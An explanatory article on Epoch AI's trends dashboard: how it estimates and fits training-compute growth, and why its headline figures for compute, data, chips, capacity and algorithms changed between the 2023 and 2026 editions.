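# Epoch AI's trends dashboard and how its growth estimates changed

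## What is Epoch AI's trends dashboard, and how does it arrive at a growth rate?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence and uses them to forecast the field's direction. It dates its founding to 2021 and keeps a public database of machine-learning systems going back to 1950. Its trends dashboard is a web page that summarizes this work in a handful of headline numbers, many of them annual growth rates, for quantities such as the computation developers use to train a model. Epoch has reworked the page repeatedly since 2023. Only two headline subjects, training compute and hardware, appear in both the first edition and the edition of 5 November 2026.

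### The launch in April 2023

Epoch published the dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends* (2023), on 11 April 2023. The announcement by Epoch AI described a practical problem: the relevant data lay scattered across many papers, and gathering them accurately took expertise. The new page brought them together under six subjects:

- training compute
- model size, meaning the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts)
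- the supply and use of training data
- the efficiency of hardware
- improvements in algorithms
- spending on training runs

The dashboard showed confidence intervals beside its numbers, along with labels for how sure Epoch was of each result and links to the underlying research. Epoch wanted these details to show readers how far to trust a figure and where more work was needed. It also promised regular updates and asked for corrections.

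In the announcement, Epoch AI attributed the growth in training compute to better hardware and rising investment, and said that algorithms and compute had contributed "by comparable amounts" to better performance. The first claim is nearly true by definition, since a developer who wants more computation must either spend more or get more for each dollar. The second is an estimate and is less stable. By May 2024, Epoch AI was attributing about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to larger scale.

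Epoch AI posted the same text on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A reader asked whether the prediction that text would run out by 2040 covered only text written by people. The respondent said it did, and that the "soft consensus" at Epoch was that data would probably limit scaling less than compute would, because generated text and more efficient use of data would make up for the shortage. The respondent acknowledged that this view rested more on intuition than on rigorous research.

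### Estimating the compute of a single model

Training compute is the best example of how the dashboard arrives at a growth rate. The calculation starts with one number per model, the total floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. (FLOP/s is a measure of a chip's speed.) Some developers publish the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, explains what the staff do when a developer does not.

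Where they can, they count operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two plus four makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

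Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those only the active part counts.

Epoch uses the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model that introduced the now-dominant design for language models, as a worked example. Its layers together use 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token in the forward pass, and tripling that figure includes the backward pass. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The six-times shortcut, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, would give 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold many parameters but require almost no arithmetic.

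The other main method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak that the chip achieves in practice. The developer of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported using roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 30%, that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch assumed both the 30% and the number format, on which the peak speed depends. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, and at 50% ImageGPT's total would rise to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. An earlier Epoch guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, lists published utilisation figures as far apart as 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Because utilisation is so uncertain, Epoch prefers to count operations.

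Some developers disclose too little for either method, so Epoch AI estimates compute from their models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that would match the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since they already assume a relationship between the two.

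Each entry in the database has a confidence grade. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, because its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Taken literally, the grade implies a 90% range of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a growth rate of 5x per year, compute would take more than four years to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

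### Choosing the models

The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and a trend line normally uses only some of them. One common subset is the "notable" models. A model qualifies if it meets any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
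- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest
- historical significance, or the judgement of Epoch's staff that it matters as much as the others

The bar has moved. In May 2024 a thousand citations were enough, and the criteria that Epoch AI listed then did not mention cost.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines "frontier" models, a narrower group, as those that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. Analyses of language models often use the top 5 instead, as Epoch AI did in a study of how long training runs last.

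These choices can affect the growth rate more than the statistical method does. In May 2024, Epoch AI used a single database to estimate growth of 4.1x per year for notable models, 5.3x for frontier models and 9.5x for notable language models. The exact cut-off for frontier models made little difference, as any limit from the top 5 to the top 20 gave between 5.15x and 5.44x.

Gaps in the data may also affect the growth estimates. Coverage is thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so the most recent part of a chart of notable models may over-represent the prominent ones.

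### Fitting the line

Epoch then plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date. On a logarithmic scale every factor of ten takes up the same height, so a quantity that multiplies by a constant factor each year forms a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

A regression finds the line that fits best. Its slope, b, is the growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so the yearly growth factor is 10 to the power b.

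Epoch AI published one such fit for notable models since 2010. The fit used 428 models and gave a growth rate of 4.7x per year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the headline on the same page gives 4.4x. Publication date explained 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and models released around the same time can still differ widely in how much compute they used. The chart includes Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and Epoch estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also includes FGN, an Earth-science model that Google DeepMind released less than a month earlier and that used about one fifty-thousandth as much.

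Epoch took the interval in that fit from the regression's standard error. In other analyses it uses the bootstrap. It draws a random sample from the list of models, allowing repeats, fits the line again, repeats this several hundred times or more, and keeps the middle 90% of the slopes. Either way, the interval measures only how much the slope would vary with a different draw of similar models. It does not cover the choice of subset or the shape of the line. Epoch AI tested the shape separately in 2024 by comparing straight lines with bent and broken ones. For frontier models, a line that bends around 2018 did better than the straight one in every resample.

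The growth rate can be precise even though estimates for individual models, such as GPT-4, are uncertain. An error that inflates every model's compute by the same factor raises the whole trend line without changing its slope, and random errors largely cancel across hundreds of models. An error that drifts over time, however, would distort the slope. Epoch AI says it assumes that its estimates are unbiased and that noise in them does not substantially change the findings.

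Changes in utilisation could introduce drift into the estimate. Among the 22 frontier models for which it had figures, Epoch AI found utilisation rising by about 1.1x per year, with an interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. Assuming a flat 30% throughout would miss that growth. The sample is small and the effect is modest next to a rate of 4x or 5x, so this seems to cast more doubt on the estimate's decimal places than on the trend.

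The same analysis split compute growth into its sources in more detail than the comparison at launch. Among 63 frontier models since 2018, the number of chips per training run grew by 1.69x per year, the length of runs by 1.53x and the speed of each chip by 1.41x. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each source's share is its logarithm divided by the sum. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for about a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6x per year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because different models lack different pieces of data. Among the models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.3x per year, which nearly matches the direct measurement.

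### Converting between units

A switch on the dashboard shows the same growth in three ways. For a yearly factor g, the formulas are:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log g

orders of magnitude (OOM) per year = log₁₀ g

The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a growth rate of 5x per year for the training compute of frontier language models. This equals 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or a doubling every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 5.2 months, where 0.301 and 0.699 are the base-10 logarithms of 2 and 5. The page also reports that compute has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 0.7 OOM per year, that four-OOM increase would take 5.7 years, so the two figures are consistent.

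The choice of unit affects how large an uncertainty looks. Epoch AI gives an interval of 4x to 6x per year around the 5x figure. As doubling times, those limits are 6 months and 4.6 months, which look close together. Over five years, though, 4x per year compounds to about 1,000x and 6x to about 7,800x.

### What the page measures

| Edition | Headline measures |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Training compute, model size, data, hardware efficiency, algorithmic improvements, investment |
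| June 2024 | Training compute, training data, computational performance, algorithmic improvements, training costs |
| December 2025 | Among others: Epoch Capabilities Index, stock of Nvidia computing power, FLOP/s per dollar, training compute, algorithmic progress |
| November 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, computing power of newly sold AI chips, training compute, time to build a data centre, largest data centre, chip performance per dollar |

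The dashboard's name and contents have both changed. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* lists it as "Key trends and figures in machine learning". The June 2024 edition, titled *Machine Learning Trends*, no longer included model size in its headline list and had a new section on biological models further down. Parameter counts stayed in the database, where they are used in the compute formula.

The list changed more in later editions. In 2023, every subject except the algorithms was an input to models, and none measured what finished models could do. The later editions open with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They also track the industry's physical expansion. The new measures grew out of new datasets. Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 describes work on the index and a project that tracks large data centres through satellite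 images and permits. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has its own headline, which gives its record capacity as equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips but doesn't include a growth rate.

The ECI's growth rate is measured in points added per year, so it has no doubling time. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*, a third-party page with a copy of the 9 December 2025 edition, shows 15.5 points per year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The November 2026 edition has 14 points per year. The lower figure isn't evidence of a slowdown, because it falls inside the old interval and covers a different period. Epoch AI now counts from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

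The measure of computing power changed between those two editions. The December 2025 edition used the total stock of Nvidia chips, while the November 2026 edition used the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, from an analysis that Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You had published a week earlier in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The stock and sales grow at the same rate only while growth is steady. When sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows later, so the two headline figures aren't directly comparable. Algorithmic progress, a headline in the first three editions, is missing from the latest.

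The page still had certainty labels in December 2025, when it marked training compute "Confident" and algorithmic progress "Likely". The text of the November 2026 edition has no such labels and no 90% intervals beside its headline numbers. Epoch still calculates intervals, such as 4x to 6x for training compute, but publishes them elsewhere on its site.

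## How fast did Epoch say training compute was growing, and why did the figure change?

Since 2018, researchers have estimated the growth of training compute at anywhere from under 1.5x to more than 11x per year, mostly because they counted different models and covered different years. Epoch's figure for all notable models has barely changed, but its figure for the largest models has changed considerably, partly because of two Go-playing programs from 2017.

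| Published | Models covered | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, OpenAI | 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| 2022, Epoch | 98 milestone models, 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| 2022, Epoch | 16 large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| May 2024, Epoch | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| May 2024, Epoch | Top 10 by compute, 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
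| May 2024, Epoch | Top 10 by compute, after 2018 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| November 2026, Epoch | Top 5 language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

### From OpenAI's estimate to the 2022 paper

The 3.4-month doubling time came from Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI, who estimated the compute behind 15 systems and found a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018. Epoch's first estimate, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), showed much slower growth. The paper covered 123 "milestone" systems, chosen by criteria much like those Epoch later used for notable models. For the 98 models from 2010 onwards, it found a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Before 2010, compute had doubled only about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law.

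The new estimate showed much slower growth than OpenAI's mainly because it covered a longer period. In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet (an image-recognition network of September 2012) to AlphaZero (a game-playing system that DeepMind published in December 2017). The 31 models in that window, twice as many as OpenAI had, gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. The size of the new dataset therefore can't be the main reason for the slower rate, although Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, stressed that it was about ten times larger than OpenAI's.

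In the same appendix, compute doubled every 3.7 months before December 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, but every 5.7 months over the two periods together. Growth is slower over the combined period because the first trend line ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts lower, near 5 × 10¹⁹. A few very large game-playing systems had probably pulled up the end of the first line.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain the pattern with two trends. They thought compute for most models had kept growing as before, while from late 2015 large companies began a separate line of "large-scale" models, whose compute was far higher but grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months. They acknowledged that the evidence for this was weak. They had only 16 large-scale models, and the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 7.7 to 17.1 months. They had also picked out the large-scale models by eye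 and then chosen a statistical cut-off to match, though other reasonable cut-offs gave similar rates. They suggested that the slower growth might be due to the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets, or large models that companies had not disclosed.

Epoch AI wrote in its 2022 summary that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, but the trend line in the paper rises from 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 60 million. The larger figure is closer to the gap between a small model of 2010 and the largest of 2022, so it shouldn't be quoted alongside a doubling time of five to six months.

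### The 2024 reanalysis

By May 2024 Epoch had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. The 4.1x rate for these models had a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x, and Epoch concluded that the trend had held. That conclusion depended heavily on the older data. The estimate for only the models released after the 2022 analysis was 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, which is consistent with growth having slowed or sped up considerably.

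The figure for frontier models changed because Epoch redefined the term. The 2022 rule selected models whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time, on a logarithmic scale, so adding small models to the database could change which large ones qualified. Epoch replaced it with the top-10 rule. When Epoch applied both rules to the same years of its 2024 data, the old rule gave growth of 3.7x per year and the new one gave 5.3x.

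The 5.3x figure also averages over a faster early period and a slower later one. Using only data from before GPT-3's release in mid-2020, Epoch measured frontier growth of 6.9x per year. After about 2018 the rate was 4.2x, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown was that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

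In 2023 Lohn had already found, using Epoch's data, that frontier growth had slowed after about 2017. Epoch replied that Lohn's method, which chose models by comparing them with the previous record holder, was more sensitive to outliers than a top-10 rule, but Epoch got a similar result with its own rule. Epoch still ended its analysis by arguing for "a growth trend that has not slowed down in recent years", which is compatible with the slowdown only if "recent" means since 2018.

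Epoch recommended summarizing these estimates as "4-5x/year". The top models of individual companies gave roughly similar yearly rates: 5.3x for OpenAI, 4.9x for Google DeepMind and 7.1x for Meta, all with wide intervals. Narrower selections were too uncertain to be useful. OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone gave 10.9x, but this was based on five models and had an interval of 4x to 63x.

The dashboard's headline figure is now 5x per year, at the top of that range, because Epoch AI now reports the rate for frontier language models since 2020. Its 2024 estimate for the ten largest language models was already 5.0x per year from mid-2020. The estimate has since become more precise, with the interval narrowing from 3.1x–7.3x to 4x–6x. The switch from the top ten models to the top five probably matters little, since the 2024 frontier rate hardly depended on the cut-off.

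Training compute for language models grew faster before 2020 because the largest of them started far below the largest systems in other areas of AI and caught up at about the time of GPT-3. This catch-up growth also makes the 2024 estimate of 9.5x for all notable language models since 2017 a poor guide to how fast the biggest developers were increasing compute.

Epoch AI still has a separate page for notable models, which lists training compute growth of 4.4x a year in the headline and 4.7x in the fitted trend. The doubling times differ little, at 5.6 and 5.4 months, but over ten years the higher rate compounds to almost twice as much compute. Epoch doesn't explain the mismatch.

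### The AlphaGo estimates

The two Go-playing programs are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. For years they appeared to have used far more training compute than anything else of their time, and several arguments about a slowdown depended on them.

In 2021, Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth had stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues replied that both Lyzhov and OpenAI had few data points and had fitted a single trend where there were two.

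The AlphaGo programs' effect on the estimated growth rate depends as much on where they fall in the period studied as on their size. Such systems made the trend line steeper in OpenAI's analysis because they came at the end, and flatter in the 2022 paper because they came near the start of the large-scale era. Among models that set compute records from 2016 to 2022, leaving out the two AlphaGo programs shortened the doubling time only from 8.5 to 7.5 months, but raised the share of variation that the trend line explained from 66% to 93%.

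In 2024 Epoch AI left both AlphaGo programs out of its slowdown estimate, on the grounds that they had used most of their compute to simulate games, which is unusual in machine learning. Epoch reported that including them lowered recent frontier growth from 4.2x to 3.3x per year. That drop looks less serious in light of the appendix. The 3.3x figure comes from a trend line whose slope changes in 2018 but which isn't allowed to jump. A line that was also allowed to jump fitted the data better by Epoch's main criterion, and it gave 4.35x with the AlphaGo programs and 4.82x without them. Epoch says in a footnote that it prefers this second line when the programs are included, but the main text uses the 3.3x figure from the first.

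Since then Epoch has cut its estimates for both programs to roughly a three-hundredth of their former size. It now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. Lyzhov's ratio implies an old value of about 2 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero, given 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The change must have come after spring 2024, because Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, still counted both programs above 10²³ FLOP that April, and Epoch still treated them as outliers in May.

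Epoch seems to have given no public reason for the revision. Its *Changelog*, which covers the documentation from June 2024 to July 2025, doesn't mention it. The written definition didn't change either. The *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, told staff to calculate compute from GPU-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", the steps that adjust a model's parameters, and Epoch used the same words in November 2026. The two methods should roughly agree for most models, but not for AlphaGo Zero, because GPU-hours include the simulated games and gradient updates leave them out. Epoch may have switched from GPU-hours to gradient updates, which would explain a drop of this size.

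If the new values are right, Lyzhov's stall disappears. The largest model in Epoch's table up to the end of 2017 is then GNMT, a 2016 Google translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as GNMT, whereas under the old values it used 1.5 times as much as the largest model from that period.

The milder slowdown around 2018 may well still appear in the revised data. On current values, compute grew about 11x per year from AlexNet to GNMT and about 2.9x per year from GNMT to GPT-3. That is a crude comparison of three models, and Epoch does not appear to have repeated its full test with the revised numbers. Including the AlphaGo programs in that test would probably make little difference now, because in the current table AlphaGo Zero ranked only fifth in compute when it came out and AlphaGo Master tenth. The result should look much like the one Epoch got by excluding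 them.

### Checking the rate against later models

The table below compares the training compute of later models with projections from GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) at growth rates of 4x and 5x per year. Epoch AI made this comparison in 2024 for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google DeepMind's largest model of 2023. The table uses exact release dates and adds two later models from xAI.

| Model | Release | Predicted at 4x | Predicted at 5x | Epoch's estimate | Implied growth |
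|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5x |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.2x |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.4x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.2x |

All four models fall between the two predictions. The first two are weak evidence, because Epoch already had them in its data when it chose the 4–5x range. The Grok models came out later, so they are a fair test. Grok 4 implies growth of 4.3x per year when measured from Gemini Ultra instead of GPT-3, so the rate held up after Epoch published it.

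In 2020, Epoch could have predicted this growth only loosely. Data from before GPT-3 showed training compute growing 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Extended to July 2025, those rates give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4 falls within that range, but the range is so wide that a miss was unlikely.

The implied growth rates also depend on which models are chosen as the start and end points. The rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is 4.2x a year, but it rises to 4.7x if the starting point is Meena, a Google chatbot from four months earlier that used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If Epoch's compute estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by up to a factor of three, the rate from GPT-3 could be anywhere from 3.4x to 5.3x.

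Compute for the top models also grows less smoothly than a yearly rate suggests. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that, at 4x per year, the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year. None of the 2024 models in Epoch's current table did, and none used more compute than Gemini Ultra, so the year ended without a new record. Grok 3 followed in February 2025 with seven times Gemini Ultra's compute. The prediction was seven weeks early, which is a small miss for a trend.

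### Missing estimates since 2025

The check stops at Grok 4 because Epoch AI still called it the largest known training run in September 2026, fourteen months after its release. If training compute had grown 4x or 5x a year from GPT-3 until that month, the largest run would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ or 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 4 or 15 times Grok 4's total. Either the largest runs have been growing much more slowly, or developers have trained larger models whose compute Epoch can't estimate.

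Epoch AI's data is probably incomplete. The newest entry in its table of notable models dates from September 2025. The table has no general-purpose Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024), no closed OpenAI model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and no Anthropic model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). In November 2026, Epoch AI had a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its whole database, or 38%.

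Epoch AI explained in July 2026 that it bases some entries on leaks or benchmark scores when developers disclose little. In other cases, a company says only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, which fits a wide range of compute totals. Epoch marks the most speculative entries with a question mark on its charts.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores gets harder as training methods improve, because a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI therefore compared the leading language models of 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. Estimates for newer closed models would need a similarly up-to-date comparison group with known compute, but frontier developers often don't publish that figure.

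This lack of disclosure can look like a slowdown. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as a possible cause of the slower large-scale trend, but the missing models were a minor issue then. Now they may include most frontier models. If the data behind the dashboard's 5x figure have the same gap as the table of notable models, that figure describes growth up to about the middle of 2025 and provides little information about the year since.

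## How did the figures for data, chips, algorithms and cost change?

Most of Epoch's other headline figures changed because Epoch began to measure something different. The clearest real-world change was in chip sales, which grew about sixfold in 2023 and much more slowly afterwards.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text data | High-quality text used up around 2024–2026, all text around 2040 | Usable public text fully used between 2026 and 2032 | One adjusted stock replaced two quality classes |
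| Chips | Speed doubles every 2.3 years | Performance per dollar rises 49% a year | A different quantity |
| Computing capacity | 2.3x per year | 3.3x, then 2.5x | Different chips and periods, and sales instead of stock |
| Algorithms | Compute needs halve every 9 months (image models) | Every 8 months (language models), later with a much wider interval | A new field, then new data |
| Training cost | 2–3x per year | 3.5x per year | Not stated, possibly a switch to language models |

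### Data

Epoch's early projections began with *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The paper projected that high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, would run out around 2024 to 2026, and all text around 2040. Its 2024 rewrite replaced these categories with a single stock of public text written by people.

They had good reason to drop the split. Other researchers had found in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked sources could. The revised paper therefore starts with all the text on web pages that search engines index, then adjusts it:

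usable stock ≈ raw text × share worth keeping × gain from repetition

The raw text totals about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use 10% to 40% of it without hurting performance, and that training on the same text several times was as useful as training on three to five times as much fresh text. Middle values for both adjustments give roughly 400 trillion tokens, the paper's estimate of the stock when it would be fully used. The June 2024 dashboard listed about 300 trillion.

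Across about 80 language models, training sets had grown 2.4x per year since 2010, and the largest held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate the largest would reach 400 trillion in about four years, which fits the paper's median date of 2028, though the full projection also allows for limits on compute. A training run of that size would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The date comes a year earlier if developers "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run.

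Under the new definition, good text was projected to run out later, probably because filtered web pages now counted towards the supply. Text as a whole was projected to run out sooner, probably because most raw web text no longer counted.

Progress would not necessarily stop once developers had used the whole stock. Epoch said in a 2023 forum reply that data would probably not be a big obstacle, and Villalobos and colleagues argued for this view more fully in 2024. Models can generate text themselves, and OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day. Developers can also use data from other fields, or find methods that learn more from less. Generated text worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but repeated training on a model's own output could make results worse. Using private messages and social media posts would postpone running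 out of data by only about a year and a half, and would violate users' privacy. The 2024 paper describes its case for alternative sources as mostly qualitative, and it supports the 2023 opinion with examples rather than a forecast.

### Chips

In June 2024 Epoch AI reported that speed had doubled every 2.3 years across 47 AI chips, or grown about 35% per year. The November 2026 headline figure is for performance per dollar, which has risen 49% a year since 2023. The older figure instead tracks the peak speed of chip designs in a given number format, regardless of price or sales. A switch to less precise numbers on specialised circuits brought a further tenfold gain, which Epoch listed separately.

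For the newer figure, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so popular chips dominate the average. Most of the gain came from buyers moving to newer chips. Nvidia's H100 offered only about 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023. The average rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as sales shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the 49% rate, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, describes neither period well.

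This rate matches the longer record. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, or 49% more each year over nine years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave a similar rate. It found that the cost of a given level of performance fell 30% a year, which means 43% more performance per dollar. These figures show little sign that hardware progress has sped up since the 2024 dashboard.

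The measure uses prices that are not directly comparable. Epoch counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. If spending shifted from Nvidia to Google, the average would rise even without a technical advance.

### Computing capacity

The growth rates for the industry's computing power cover different chips and different years. For the 2.3x rate, Epoch AI estimated the stock of Nvidia chips in operation from 2019 to the end of 2024. It started with the data centres it knew about, which accounted for roughly 20% of Nvidia's data-centre chip sales, and scaled up from there to match the company's revenue. It then subtracted chips likely to have failed, assuming an average life of five years.

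The 3.3x rate, which Epoch AI published in January 2026, covers all the major chip designers since 2022. Its headline describes total available capacity, but Epoch AI fitted the trend to the computing power sold in each quarter. The 2.5x rate also describes quarterly sales, but it starts in 2024.

The starting date matters because a trend line from 2022 includes the 2023 sales boom, while one from 2024 leaves it out. In the January data, sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later, a factor of 5.9.

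Gaps in coverage probably pushed the 3.3x rate up as well. Figures for companies other than Nvidia and Google start in 2024, and including them adds a third to sales in the first quarter of that year. Epoch judged the effect on the growth rate "likely minimal" because these companies made up less than 10% of the total. That is true of all the chips sold since 2022, but the trend line uses quarterly sales, and they made up 25% of those. If that whole increase came from missing data, the growth rate without it would be about 2.9x. The real effect must be smaller, since some of these companies were already selling chips before 2024.

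The boom hardly appears in Epoch AI's older series. The estimated stock of Nvidia computing power grew only 1.7x in 2023, its slowest year since 2019, and then 2.7x in 2024. Growth was low partly because of the delay between buying a chip and switching it on, and partly because new H100s joined a large stock of older A100s. The estimate of the A100 stock may also have been too high. If A100s supplied nearly all of their generation's computing power, the older method implies that about 1.7 million entered service in 2022, whereas the newer data puts sales that year at about 700,000.

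Both rates describe quarterly sales, so the fall from about 6x to 2.5x is a real slowdown. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but this slowing is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. In a separate comparison published in November 2026, Epoch AI found that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, close to the headline rate.

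### Algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch's first estimate of this effect came from image models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu, which found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. That study attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. These estimates were probably the basis for the 2023 dashboard's claim that algorithms and compute had contributed comparable amounts.

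Ho and colleagues then made an estimate for language models. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on standard collections of text, and began with a known relationship between a model's error, its number of parameters N and its training tokens D:

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

A and B are constants, and α and β set how quickly the error falls as the model and its data grow. They added time to the equation by assuming that better algorithms multiply the "effective" size of the model and of its data by a constant factor each year, so a 2023 model performs like a larger 2013 model trained on more text. Fitting the equation shows how much extra N or D a year of progress is equivalent to. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective model size and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every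 8.4 months.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" gave a central estimate of 8.4 months for the halving time, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, which the June 2024 dashboard displayed. Those limits correspond to growth of 5.3x and 1.8x per year. The paper compared about 90 versions of its equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Some versions let α and β differ between designs or change over time, and they did nearly as well as the chosen one. The data therefore couldn't rule out that newer algorithms help large models more than small ones, a possibility that later became the main point of dispute.

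The 2023 claim that algorithms and scale contributed comparably concerns a different field from the 2024 estimate that scale supplied two-thirds of the gain, so the two figures don't show that algorithms became less important. Over the decade, compute for language models had risen by about seven orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by 4.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 22,000. Dividing the total gain in that proportion attributes 62% of it to scale, close to Epoch's two-thirds.

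The estimate has since become much less certain. Anson Ho, its joint first author, reassessed it in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving his own view, not necessarily Epoch's. The central figure was still 3x per year, but with updated data the interval ran from 1.5x to 64x. Ho also accepted researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

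### Scale or better data?

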